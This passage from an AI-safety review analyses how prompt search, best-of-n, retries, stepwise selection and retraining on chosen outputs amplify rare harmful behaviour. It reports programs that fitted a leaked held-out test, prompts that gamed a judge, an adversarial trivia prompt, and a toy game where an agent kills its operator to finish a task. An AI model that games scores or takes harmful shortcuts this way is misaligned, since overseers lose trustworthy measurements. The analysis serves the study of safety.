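Three of the cryptography task descriptions mistakenly revealed the held-out setting. Four winning programs contained special code for that setting and passed the held-out test. The figures above count them as successes, so the failure rate understates how often programs fitted the test.

Gallego then repeated these three tasks with all three models, once with the original descriptions and once with the revealing lines removed. Without those lines, the special code that had come from the leak disappeared, but the number of programs that passed barely changed: seven of nine passed with the leak and eight of nine without it. The special code had been unnecessary in most cases, but in one it had hidden a real failure. On the held-out setting, GPT-5.5's program ran 2.3 times as fast as the starting program when the description revealed that setting, and 0.68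 times as fast when it did not.

On one task, the redaction did not stop GPT-5.5 from writing code for the held-out setting, which is a published standard that the model could guess. The model tuned the code equally well for every likely setting, so the program did work. But when a held-out setting comes from a short public list, passing the test mainly shows that the model can recall the list.

#### How far feedback can inflate a score

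Gallego also proves a bound on how misleading a score can become. Suppose the loop scores each program on N test cases drawn at random, scores span a range of width B, and the search receives k bits of feedback. Then with probability at least 1 − β, the winner's true average score is no more than r below its measured one, where

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

The proof starts from the same count as the ceiling on rare events. With k bits of feedback, a search can produce at most about 2ᵏ different programs across all its possible runs. For a program fixed in advance, a standard inequality limits the chance that its average on N random cases is far above its true average. Adding up these chances over all the programs the search could produce gives r.

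With ten yes-or-no answers and β = 0.05, about 530 test cases are enough to reduce r to a tenth of the score range. But Gallego's loop reported exact speeds, which could carry 1,920 bits over ten rounds. The same precision would then require about 67,000 cases, and the loop used three. With three cases, r is larger than the whole score range even for ten yes-or-no answers, so the bound gives no guarantee about the measured speeds. A second theorem shows that the bound has roughly the right form. If programs can recognize individual test cases, as many of the winners did, a search given only which of two programs scored higher can inflate its score by an amount that also grows with the square root of k/N.

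An average score thus becomes inflated only slowly as the search gets more feedback, while the upper bound on a rare event's probability doubles with every bit. An average over many cases is so rarely far off that the search would have to try a huge number of programs to find one with a very misleading score. A rare harm occurs if the search reaches just one prompt or program that causes it. A team with 530 test cases could therefore trust its average score and still miss a harm whose probability the search had raised from one in a million to one in a thousand.

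### Prompts compared with weights and samples

Training, best-of-n and prompt search can all exploit the same flaw in a score. If a judge gives long answers higher scores, training makes the model wordier, best-of-n picks the wordiest sample, and prompt search adds an instruction to elaborate. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares the three methods by what they change and what limits them. The paper proposes a framework and reports no new experiments with language models.

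Training changes the model's weights, which are hard to interpret, but developers can penalize large changes in the model's behaviour. Best-of-n doesn't change the model, and the number of draws limits how far the outputs can shift. Prompt search produces text that anyone can read, but nothing comparable limits its effect on behaviour. Unlike the penalty used in training, a limit on the number of edits restricts the prompt's wording rather than the model's behaviour, and a one-line addition can change far more answers than a long one.

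Wahi also uses an invented example with five possible outputs to show that no method is always the safest. The outputs' true quality averages 0.31 before any optimization. When the score overrates two rare, poor outputs, best-of-n raises the average to 0.68, but it then falls towards 0.10 as the number of draws increases. A restricted adjustment that stands in for a prompt ends at 0.60, because it cannot concentrate entirely on the worst output. When the score instead overrates a bad output that is already common, the same adjustment ends at 0.04. Limiting how far a method can move the model therefore gives little protection when the scorer overrates bad outputs that the model already produces often.

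The paper's main practical example comes from Wahi's own work on software that reviews contracts and code. A judge model compared the system's explanations with those of human reviewers. One revision of the prompt raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The case is weak evidence of how common such failures are, because it covers one private system and has no controlled comparison. But it does show how much a change in wording alone can widen the gap between a score and the quality of the work.

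### How much an auditor can learn by reading the prompt

Biddulph and Carroll argue that optimized prompts make safer systems possible because people can inspect and edit what the search has learned. A prompt search produces one text, usually no longer than a page or two, whose instructions apply to every later call. A reviewer who finds the script for believers knows how the system will treat trusting users before any of them use it. Training gives reviewers nothing as direct, and monitoring a trained model's reasoning reveals problems only one answer at a time. Biddulph and Carroll could also cut prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95 percent of the reward. The shorter versions stated the hack just as often, with fewer irrelevant lines for a reviewer to read.

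But an optimizer can record only the effects it has detected, and a prompt can also change behaviour through side effects. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective so that it searched for prompts that made a model fail. The search could add harmless information but could not contradict the task. The prompt it found contained a few pieces of trivia (honey never spoils, dolphins sleep with one eye open) along with the normal instructions for formatting an answer. It cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems from 76 to 10 percent. Most answers ended with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number. A reviewer might have deleted the trivia as clutter, but would have been unlikely to guess its effect.

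That search selected for damage, so it proves that such prompts exist but doesn't show how often an ordinary search would keep one. A search for higher scores would reject this particular prompt, but it could keep an equally innocent-looking line whose side effect the score doesn't measure.

Biddulph and Carroll saw similar effects when they tried to remove hacks. In a few cases, harmless-looking remnants of a prompt still encouraged hacking. Describing the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the hinted answer more often. Advice to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" led it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would probably notice that such lines look odd or unnecessary. This seems plausible for a one-page prompt when the reader already suspects a problem, but less so for a long prompt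 full of legitimate technical advice.

Some harmful behaviour may leave no trace in the prompt. In an earlier version of the word game, the model rarely criticized its own answers whatever the prompt contained, so the optimizer did not need to add an instruction against self-criticism. A clean prompt is therefore weak evidence of safety when the model already tends to misbehave. Inspecting prompts for harmful instructions also depends on using methods like GEPA that write in plain language, because optimizers that search directly over strings of tokens can produce effective prompts that nobody can read.

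Even an obvious edit to a prompt can affect its score in an unexpected way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an early prototype in which an optimizer rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. One revision replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then wrote text without any ratings, and the surrounding software recorded each missing rating as a 3. Those 3s were closer on average to the reference ratings than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the search selected the prompt with the placeholder. Anyone reading that prompt would have seen that the guide was missing, but they could not have understood why it won without knowing how the software handled missing ratings.

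For rare harms, reading the prompt helps most against exploits that the optimizer found and described, since these are the ones a search can make common. The evidence that reading works comes from behaviour that appeared in a large share of answers. None of these experiments tested whether a reader could tell that a prompt had raised a harm from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the trivia suggests that the wording might not reveal it.

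## Selection that accumulates over steps, layers and retraining

A single product can use an optimized prompt, retry failed calls, rank the replies that pass and let the user regenerate. The factor for each selection may be modest, but the factors multiply. They also multiply when software chooses among candidates at every step of a long task, and when developers train a new model on outputs that people chose from the old one.

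### Layers

Suppose a chat app calls its model up to five times, until a filter accepts a reply. The app prepares four replies this way and shows the one with the highest score. The user then keeps the best of three displayed answers. If a single call produces a harmful reply once in a million, the chance of a harmful reply is at most 5 in a million after the retries, 20 in a million after the scoring and 60 in a million after the user's choice. This is the n-fold ceiling again, because the user's answer is selected from the results of up to 60 calls.

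Perhaps nobody knows that the factor is 60. The user sees three answers, the team that runs the scorer sees four candidates, and the retry code counts five attempts. If a different company supplies each part, there may be no log of all 60 calls.

The risk reaches this ceiling only if every layer favours the harmful reply. If the score is unrelated to whether a reply is harmful, the scorer's factor is 1 instead of 4, and the total falls to 15. If the scorer ranks nine in ten harmful replies last and the rest first, its factor is 0.4 and the total is 6. A scorer that always ranks harmful replies last nearly eliminates them.

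The total also depends on whether the layers make the same mistakes. Suppose the scorer and the user each accept one harmful reply in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one harmful reply in a hundred gets past both, and the overall factor is 0.6, so the product is safer than a single call. If they accept the same harmful replies, the factor is 6. Shared mistakes are likely when one layer learns from another. Chai's reward model, for example, learned which replies its users would not retry.

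### Steps

Suppose an agent needs ten steps to finish a task. A program could generate eight complete runs and keep the best, or generate eight candidates for each step and continue from the best one. Both methods generate 80 steps. Choosing among complete runs makes no event more than 8 times as likely. Choosing at every step can multiply the probability of a particular run by up to 8 each time, and so by up to 8¹⁰, or about a billion, over the whole task.

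How close an event can come to this ceiling depends on how many of the agent's choices it requires. Some harms, such as deleting a database, take a single action. If the probability of that action is at most 10⁻⁹ at every step, then eight candidates at each of ten steps give it 80 chances to appear, so its total probability is at most 8 × 10⁻⁸ even if the selector always picks it. The 10⁻⁹ limit must hold whatever happened before, because a selector could favour ordinary steps that lead to a situation where the action is much more likely.

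A plan that requires a particular choice at all ten steps can gain far more. The table assumes the selector picks the required choice whenever it appears among the candidates.

| Probability of each choice | Plan without selection | Best of 8 complete runs | Best of 8 at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 10⁻²⁰ | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ | 8 × 10⁻¹² |

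The multiplier is largest in the bottom row, at about 760 million, but the plan's probability is still negligible there. Selection at each step is most dangerous for plans made of fairly common choices. These plans may also be the hardest to recognize, because no single step looks unusual.

The same effect makes this kind of selection useful, because without selection ten good steps in a row are as rare as ten bad ones, and outstanding long runs are exponentially rare in human behaviour. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a simple case in which the score is an average over m independent parts. If a program chooses among complete outputs, the number of samples it needs to beat the usual score by a fixed amount grows exponentially with m, but if it chooses part by part, the number of candidates it needs does not depend on m.

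Language models can apply this method within a single answer by choosing among short blocks of text. Beirami and colleagues note that this effectively scores an exponentially large number of complete answers. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses the standard upper bound on the KL divergence, which is the best-of-n formula multiplied by the number of blocks. Choosing among eight candidates ten times therefore gives a bound of 12 nats, compared with 1.2 for choosing once. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), which used blocks of 16 tokens (short pieces of text), the bound rose from 2.9 nats with two candidates per block to 27.7 with sixteen. The 27.7 figure corresponds to about 15 blocks per answer, so the selection factor for a particular answer could be as high as 16¹⁵, or about 10¹⁸.

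Real selectors fall far short of these ceilings because they make mistakes. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) finds that models that score partial solutions often fail to keep a valid candidate, and that adding candidates helps only a little. If the selector in the table's middle row picks at random half the time, the plan's probability falls from 0.4 percent to 0.002 percent, still about 180,000 times its value without selection.

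Consistently selecting against the plan at even one step has a much larger effect than noise. If the selector favours the plan's choice at nine steps but avoids it whenever possible at the tenth, the plan continues past the tenth only when all eight candidates make its choice. Its total probability is then 6 × 10⁻¹¹, lower than with no selection. A safety check that reliably blocks one necessary step can therefore cancel the effect of nine selections in the plan's favour.

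### The murderous shortcut

In the examples so far, each choice had a fixed probability. In a toy model known as the murderous shortcut game, a harmful action makes every later step easier. An AI agent must build a tower of N toy bricks in N steps, with a human operator beside it. At each step it places a normal brick with probability 1/4, places a wobbly brick with probability 1/4, or does nothing with probability just under 1/2. With probability p = 10⁻²⁰, it presses a button that kills the operator and also places a normal brick. The model assumes that training makes the agent always succeed, and represents this by conditioning on success, which means keeping only the successful runs, in their original proportions.

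If wobbly bricks are acceptable, the button gives the agent almost no advantage. The chance that a successful run contains no killing is 1/(1 + 2p)ᴺ, which stays above one half until the tower has more than 10¹⁹ bricks.

In the other version, the operator is clumsy and knocks over any tower that contains a wobbly brick. While he is alive, only a normal brick will do, so each step succeeds with probability 1/4. After his death, either kind of brick works, and each step succeeds with probability 1/2. A run in which he survives therefore succeeds with probability (1/4)ᴺ. If the agent presses the button at step k, the k − 1 steps before it succeed at the lower rate and the N − k steps after it at the higher one. Adding up over k gives the odds that a successful run includes a killing:

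$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} p\left(\tfrac14\right)^{k-1}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{N-k}}{\left(\tfrac14\right)^{N}} \;=\; 4p\,(2^N - 1).$$

This calculation ignores the negligible chance that the agent presses the button twice. Each extra brick doubles the odds that a successful run includes a killing. Killings occur in 4 percent of successful runs with 60 bricks, 60 percent with 65, and more than 99.9 percent with 75. For a tower of 1,000 bricks, p would have to be about 10⁻³⁰² to keep the odds even. The result is similar if the operator knocks the tower over only some of the time, or if the agent can press the button only at the first step.

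The game leaves out the AI's goals, any tendency of training to favour some successful plans over others, and human oversight. It also assumes success, which is extremely rare without the shortcut. A program that retried complete runs of the 65-brick game would need about 5 × 10³⁸ attempts to finish one tower. If it stopped after a billion attempts, the chance that the agent had pressed the button in any of them would be below one in a billion.

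Retrying individual steps would solve the task safely. A program that checks the tower after each brick and replaces only bad steps needs about four calls per brick, or 260 in total. The chance of a killing is then about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, because the program keeps any sound step, whether or not it makes later steps easier. Even a selector that favored steps that make later ones easier could pick the button only if it appeared among the candidates.

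The game is therefore a poor model of pipelines that sample a limited number of times. It fits training better, because training can change the probabilities. But training by trial and error mostly reinforces actions the system has tried, and an action with probability 10⁻²⁰ would never come up. The danger is more realistic if the system takes milder shortcuts and learns from them that gaining control makes tasks easier, or if it can gain control through a series of fairly common steps like those in the table.

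### Retraining on selected outputs

Developers often train a model on the best of its own outputs, so that a single call becomes as good as best-of-n. The new model imitates the selected distribution instead of the original demonstrator. If they repeat the process, each later round selects from the outputs of a model that was itself trained on selected outputs.

Suppose that each round uses best-of-4, that the new model copies the chosen outputs perfectly, and that the score never changes. As in the earlier best-of-n calculation, let u be an output's position in the original model's ranking. The best of four draws from that model falls below u with probability u⁴. The copy produces outputs with this new distribution, so the best of four draws from the copy falls below u with probability (u⁴)⁴. Continuing for five rounds gives

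$$u \;\to\; u^{4} \;\to\; u^{16} \;\to\; u^{64} \;\to\; u^{256} \;\to\; u^{1024}.$$

The fifth copy therefore produces in one call what best-of-1,024 would have selected from the original model. If a harmful shortcut always gets the top score, its rate rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, and would reach 65 percent after ten rounds. The new model's logs would show one call per answer and no discarded outputs.

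In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind turned this compounding into a training method. Their algorithm repeatedly trains a model towards the better of two outputs from a slightly older version of itself. In summarization tests, the reward kept rising with repetition, while the reward from single rounds aimed at best-of-4, 8 or 16 levelled off. Google used a version of the method for several of its open Gemma models. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that developers repeat the process because one round can only match best-of-n from the original model.

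Perfect copying is a strong assumption for rare events. If developers train on 10,000 chosen outputs and the shortcut appears in four out of every million, there is a 96 percent chance that none of the training examples contains it. The next model might then lose the shortcut altogether. In the other 4 percent of cases, the shortcut appears in at least one of the 10,000 examples, which is at least a hundred times its original rate.

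#### When users choose the training data

Users, rather than developers, can select the training data. Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the JourneyDB dataset contains the ones users chose to enlarge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) is the founding analysis of what happens when each new model learns from such choices.

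The analysis assumes that users choose among K outputs by the soft best-of-n rule, with probability proportional to eʳ, where r is a score for how much they like an output. It also assumes that preferences never change, that scores have an upper limit the first model can reach or approach, and that each new model exactly reproduces the distribution of chosen outputs. Under these conditions, the average of eʳ rises every round of retraining until the model produces only the original model's highest-scoring outputs, even though nobody programmed it to maximize anything.

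Ferbach and colleagues illustrated this with a model that generated small images of ten kinds of object. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the score favoured aeroplanes, the model produced almost nothing else within ten rounds. In another run, the score was a classifier's confidence in its own label, whatever the label was. The mix of objects still became steadily more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others.

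Fresh human data can stop this growth. Let s be the share of chosen model outputs in each round's training data, with the rest coming from the original source. An event that users always choose then becomes at most Ks times as likely in each round, plus a constant contribution from the original data. If s is below 1/K, the selection factor after any number of rounds is at most

$$\frac{1-s}{1-Ks}.$$

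The logarithm of this expression is Ferbach and colleagues' bound on the KL divergence. With four options, the factor never exceeds 4 if chosen outputs make up 20 percent of the training set, but at 25 percent it no longer has a fixed limit. At 50 percent, it can reach 48 after five rounds and then roughly doubles each round. This is much slower than the growth to 1,024 without human data, but there is still no useful limit. Adding human data also works as a remedy only if the data really come from people. Human-written text would not count as a random sample of the original source if people selected it from the web partly because it resembled popular AI outputs.

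#### When selectors disagree

People often object to such calculations because real selectors are noisy and select for different things, which does slow the growth considerably. The table shows how the probability of a rare event changes over five rounds of best-of-4 selection with no fresh human data.

| How users choose | Factor per round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All always pick it | 4 | 1,024 |
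| Half always pick it, half ignore it | 2.5 | 98 |
| Half always pick it, half always reject it | 2 | 32 |
| All favour it, but choose softly (scores span 1 unit) | up to 1.9 | up to 25 |
| A fifth always pick it, the rest always reject it | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The event becomes more likely in the third row, although as many users reject it as want it. A user who wants it needs only one of the four options to contain it, so supporters can pick it up to four times as often as it appears in a single option, while opponents can only avoid picking it. With four options, a rare event becomes more likely whenever more than a quarter of users always pick it, even if everyone else rejects it.

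Disagreement among users limits how common the event can eventually become. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) prove in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* that with two conflicting groups of users, the model can settle on a mixture of what each group likes. If the groups' tastes hardly overlap, the share of outputs each group likes approaches that group's share of the choices. A harmful output can still become common under this limit. In the third row of the table, an output that starts at one in a million passes 40 percent after 21 rounds.

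Users may also disagree less over time. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, assume that users' tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. Without fresh data, an output with a large enough early lead eventually takes over. With enough reference data, the system reaches the same stable mixture from any starting point.

Some users might choose outputs to sabotage the model. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, show that retraining still converges on what genuine users like best if the saboteurs' choices correlate positively with theirs. If the correlation is negative, that guarantee fails, and mixing in real data does not restore it.

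#### Tests with language models

A harmful trait can spread even when the selector selects mildly against it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model so that its better answers tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones did not. When two answers were otherwise similar, the judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the one without the word 79 percent of the time. But a reward model trained on the judge's rankings learned to favour the word, because the better answers usually contained it.

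Best-of-16 then raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 20 to 60 percent. Selecting only for that word would have raised it to 97 percent. Training on the same preferences raised it to nearly 100 percent. Nine other biases, including brand promotion and self-preservation, also became more common under best-of-n. When Hahm and colleagues made answers with and without "AI" equally good, the increase in mentions disappeared. A layer can therefore be counted as neutral only if its score is uncorrelated with the harm, whether or not anyone intended to reward that harm.

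In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested what copying does without selection. They gave models traits such as flattery, superstition or contempt for humanity, then trained each new model on the previous one's outputs, starting from the same initial model every time. The traits mostly persisted or faded. A trait grew clearly stronger in only 12 of the 270 trials that used free-form documents, and growth usually came with a loss of coherence. Copying alone seems unlikely to make a trait keep growing, but these experiments used small datasets and easily visible traits, and could not have measured a one-in-a-million behaviour.

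Traits grew reliably when Roe and colleagues trained a model to prefer its latest outputs to those of the initial model, and continued from the latest version each time. Restarting from the initial model in every round mostly prevented this, so they suggest limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another. Restarting may give less protection when people or scorers choose the training data, because the chosen outputs still reflect the earlier selection. The calculation that led to best-of-1,024 holds even if every round starts with an untrained model, provided the model learns to copy its data well.

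## Whether the selected imitator is as safe as a selected human

A defender of imitation can accept all these calculations and reply that selection would affect people in the same way. If tests pick out a rare shortcut from a model's code, they would also pick it out from the code of human programmers. The argument has two premises:

- *Faithful copying*: for every prompt, the imitator's outputs have the same distribution as the human's.
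- *Equal treatment*: the pipeline handles an output in the same way whoever wrote it, and each call to the imitator corresponds to one request to a human.

The pipeline therefore delivers any bad event exactly as often as it would with a human in the imitator's place. The first call's output has the same distribution in both cases, so the checks pass it equally often and the next prompt also has the same distribution. The same argument applies to each later call, and so to the delivered output, whatever mixture of checks, retries and prompt search the pipeline uses. Equal treatment plays the role of the "fair" setting in the theorem of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda.

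### A weaker standard than "a person"

Under the single-call guarantee, the system would be as safe as a person, but this argument shows only that it will be as safe as the top-scoring of many attempts by people. Suppose programmers take a harmful shortcut in one task in a thousand, and the shortcut always gets the top score. A company that gave each task to 100 programmers and kept the top-scoring program would ship the shortcut 9.5 percent of the time. A perfect imitator in the same pipeline would ship it equally often, which satisfies the weaker guarantee but is about 95 times the rate for a single programmer.

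Jermyn imagines an exceptional biologist in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. This could be a real biologist "on their best day", but if the score is flawed, selection could also pick a day when the biologist faked the data.

For human extinction, the weaker standard may still be good enough. Cohen and Hutter base their claim on everyone who has ever lived, including people who came through fierce competition for power. They also argue that a human-written story about a superintelligence would not contain a working plan for taking over the world, because human authors cannot produce one. The best of a thousand such stories presumably wouldn't contain one either. This argument is weaker for pipelines that select at every step, because they can assemble long runs that no person would ever have completed. Cohen and Hutter also contrast imitators with long-term planners, which developers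 train to be as competent as possible. A pipeline that selects an imitator's outputs for competence partly resembles both.

### Imitation errors that score well

Suppose the human would never do E, so τ(E) = 0, but the imitator does it with probability δ. The human pipeline never delivers E, however many attempts it collects, but the imitator's pipeline can deliver it with probability up to nδ when it chooses among n draws, or δ/p when it retries without limit and accepts a fraction p of draws. If δ is one in 10,000, choosing the best of 1,000 draws can deliver E 9.5 percent of the time, and a retry loop that accepts one draw in a thousand can deliver it 10 percent of the time. A tester who examined 1,000 single outputs would have a 90 percent chance of never seeing E.

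If people occasionally do E and the imitator does it 100 times as often, the same selection multiplies both rates equally, so their ratio stays at about 100 while both are small. But retries may select more strongly from the imitator than from the human. They can at most double the risk from a human who passes the check half the time, but can multiply the risk from an imitator that passes only 1 percent of the time by up to 100. An imitator can therefore end up more dangerous than the person it copies even if its only flaw is that it is worse at honest work.

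Selection also removes errors, as long as they score badly. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives an example in each direction. Both involve a search for the output to which a model gives the highest probability, so the score is the probability itself. In one example, each word of a 100-word story has a one in ten chance of a spelling mistake. A typical sample contains ten mistakes, and only about three samples in 100,000 contain none (the paper's figure of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is a slip), but the most probable story has no mistakes.

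In the other example, a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a tiny share of the training data contains one of ten bad texts instead. Because the probability of a good abstract is spread over so many versions, a bad text becomes the most probable output once the bad share exceeds 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. With a share of one in a trillion, sampling would produce a bad text once in a trillion calls, but an exhaustive search for the most probable output would return one every time. This happens even if the model copies its data perfectly, so the problem can come from the data as well as from the copying.

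Real models behave this way. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) reported that a translation model gave its highest probability to an empty translation for more than half of the sentences in an English–German test set. Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable reply of LLaMA-7B, an early open model, was empty for 70.7 percent of 1,000 prompts. These searches covered every possible output. A pipeline that must first draw its candidates is much safer, because a million draws would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of including a one-in-a-trillion text.

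Training does little to prevent errors that people would never make. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study what best-of-N needs in order to find good answers. Their measure is the share of the training data's outputs that the model makes at least N times too rare:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = P_{y\sim\tau}\!\left[\frac{\tau(y)}{\mu(y)} \ge N\right].$$

They prove that best-of-N needs this share to be small, and that ordinary training on human text tends to make it small. Selection can then still find the good answers that people give. But this measure, like the KL divergence that training reduces, ignores things that people never do. If the imitator does such an E once in a hundred calls, the measure is still zero for every N of 2 or more, yet best-of-100 could deliver E 63 percent of the time.

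### Why even an ideal imitator leaves room for bad behaviour

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show that an ideal learner would have the same weakness. They study reinforcement learning with a KL penalty that keeps the trained system, π, close to an imitator, μ, of trusted people, τ. They prove that π can stay close to μ and still be infinitely far from τ, even if training has made KL(τ‖μ) small (Proposition 1, given in the first section). They also show where an imitator has to assign some probability to behaviour that people would avoid (Theorem 1).

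The theorem concerns an imitator that considers every computable model of the people and updates by Bayes' rule. Each extra bit in a model's program halves its prior weight. Any model that fits the record so far can be modified to behave as before until a simple event that has never happened, such as the first email to the White House, and then pursue high reward. Both versions have predicted the record equally well, so the modified one has less weight only because its program is Δ bits longer. The imitator must therefore give these modified models at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.

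With K for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, the extra length is

$$\Delta = K(\text{reward}) + K(\text{event}) + K\big(v\,\mu(h)\big) + d,$$

where v is the reward to beat, μ(h) is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. Once the event happens, a reward-seeking system can follow the modified model at a total KL cost of at most Δ bits, however long it continues. More training data barely helps. It makes the simplest event that has yet to happen more complex, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

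For a pipeline that samples complete runs, 2^−Δ is roughly the chance that a run switches to reward-seeking once the event has happened. If Δ were 20, a million runs would have about a 61 percent chance of including at least one such switch. But a program that searches for high-reward plans would probably need hundreds of bits, far more than best-of-n can supply. Training could reach that level more easily, as could choosing among eight candidates at each of 100 steps, which supplies up to 300 bits.

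#### The silent teacher

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues looked for this effect in Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a chat, while the unmodified model played the student. The agent received a higher reward when a small classifier judged the student's replies more positive. A hard limit kept the agent within 10 or 20 nats of the original model over a whole 256-token episode.

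When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier treated each empty reply as neutral, which gave the teacher half the maximum reward. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the episode. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, because the original model readily continues a silence once it has started. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat version in 89 percent of cases and to the 10-nat version in 85 percent.

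A retry loop that accepts one output in 22,000 also returns outputs 10 nats from the model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who responds to a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. They infer that the agent is further from people than from the model. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and blank dialogue templates may be more common on the web than silent teachers are in life. If so, the model copied its data correctly, but the data did not represent how teachers behave.

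The experiment was also small, with three usable runs at each budget, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian learner. Silence is simple for reasons other than its high reward, so the experiment did not test the theory's claim that reward-seeking plans tend to be simple. It does support the claim that an optimizer can push an imitator into a simple, unhuman pattern and then keep it there using almost no more of the budget.

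### Prompts that no person would write

An optimized prompt can be just such an unprecedented event. RyanCarey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, suggests treating a language model as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a human would write the prompt. To see why, let P(x) be the share of human documents that begin with prompt x, and P(E) the share that contain the bad event. Then

$$P(E \mid x) = \frac{P(x \text{ and } E)}{P(x)} \;\le\; \frac{P(E)}{P(x)}.$$

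If people would begin one document in a trillion with this prompt, E can be up to a trillion times as common after the prompt as it is in documents generally.

A prompt's rarity alone is a poor warning sign. The exact wording of a page-long question about bicycle repair is also rarer than one in a trillion, but human records contain many similar questions, with answers that show how people respond. There is little such evidence for text that an optimizer has tuned for a score, so we are mostly assuming that the imitator copies people faithfully there.

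A developer could test whether an imitator still behaves like people under an optimized prompt by giving people the same prompt. Someone told that honey never spoils before solving a mathematics problem would presumably still write down a number, whereas trivia of this kind cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy to 10 percent. Most people given a meaningless string of characters would ask what it meant, so an imitator that carries out a task instead is no longer behaving like them.

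### Twenty doctors

Even a perfect copy can violate equal treatment, because asking a model again differs from asking a person again. Suppose doctors call the bleeding mole harmless in 5 percent of their answers, and the model matches this figure exactly. Every doctor could have a 5 percent chance of giving reassurance each time, or one doctor in twenty could always give it while the others never do. The table shows the chance that a patient who asks twenty times hears "harmless" at least once.

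| Who answers | Every doctor wavers | One doctor in twenty always reassures |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor, who remembers and repeats the first answer | 5% | 5% |
| One doctor, who forgets each request | 64% | 5% |
| Twenty doctors, once each | 64% | 64% |
| The model, in twenty separate calls | 64% | 64% |

Suppose doctors give reassurance at different rates r, with an average of r̄. If one randomly chosen doctor is asked n times and forgets the earlier requests, the probability of at least one reassurance is the average of 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ across doctors. This is never more than 1 − (1 − r̄)ⁿ, the probability when n different doctors are asked once each. The model always has this higher probability, because each call in effect draws a new doctor as well as a new answer.

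Real doctors sometimes contradict their own earlier judgements. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* gives the example of a physician who calls a mass in a mammogram cancerous and then, on a second look, benign. But doctors may agree with themselves more than with one another. *Using the method of judgement analysis to address variations* reports how consistently eight clinicians judged cases of suspected heart failure, using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.53 to 1 when clinicians judged the same case again, and 0.10 to 0.47 between clinicians of different seniority. The sample is tiny, but other research also shows that specialists can disagree widely. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* reviews research in which the middle half of neurosurgeons' estimates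 of a patient's chance of recovery from severe brain injury ran from 10 to 40 percent. Someone who can consult many specialists and keep one opinion may therefore have a wide range of opinions to choose from.

People also react to being asked again. By the third request, a doctor would probably ask what was worrying the patient, insist on an examination or refuse to continue, though a tired doctor might give in at the fifteenth. Seeing twenty doctors instead takes weeks and costs money, and the later ones may read the earlier ones' notes. These obstacles limit selection among people, but separate calls to a model remove nearly all of them. If software puts the earlier answers in the prompt, the model has a record of them, and the appropriate comparison is one doctor under pressure, who might give reassurance more or less often than 5 percent of the time.

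Tests with only a few repeats can miss the variation that selection exploits. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) asked six models about four hospital decisions, in five independent sessions each. If an answer appears in 5 percent of calls, five sessions have a 77 percent chance of missing it. Results from one kind of question also may not carry over to another. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* finds that language models' answers vary less on real cases of rare disease than on medical exam questions.

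#### Selection can change who the model imitates

A model trained on many authors has to infer from the text so far what kind of author it is continuing. Suppose that 1 percent of the consultants in its training data are frauds, who cut a corner at every step of a project, while honest consultants cut a corner at one step in ten. At each step, a pipeline chooses the best of eight candidates using a score that favours cut corners. After three steps, 48 percent of runs contain three cut corners. In those runs, a perfect imitator continues as a fraud 91 percent of the time, because honest consultants so rarely cut three corners in a row. Overall, the model is writing as a fraud in 44 percent of runs.

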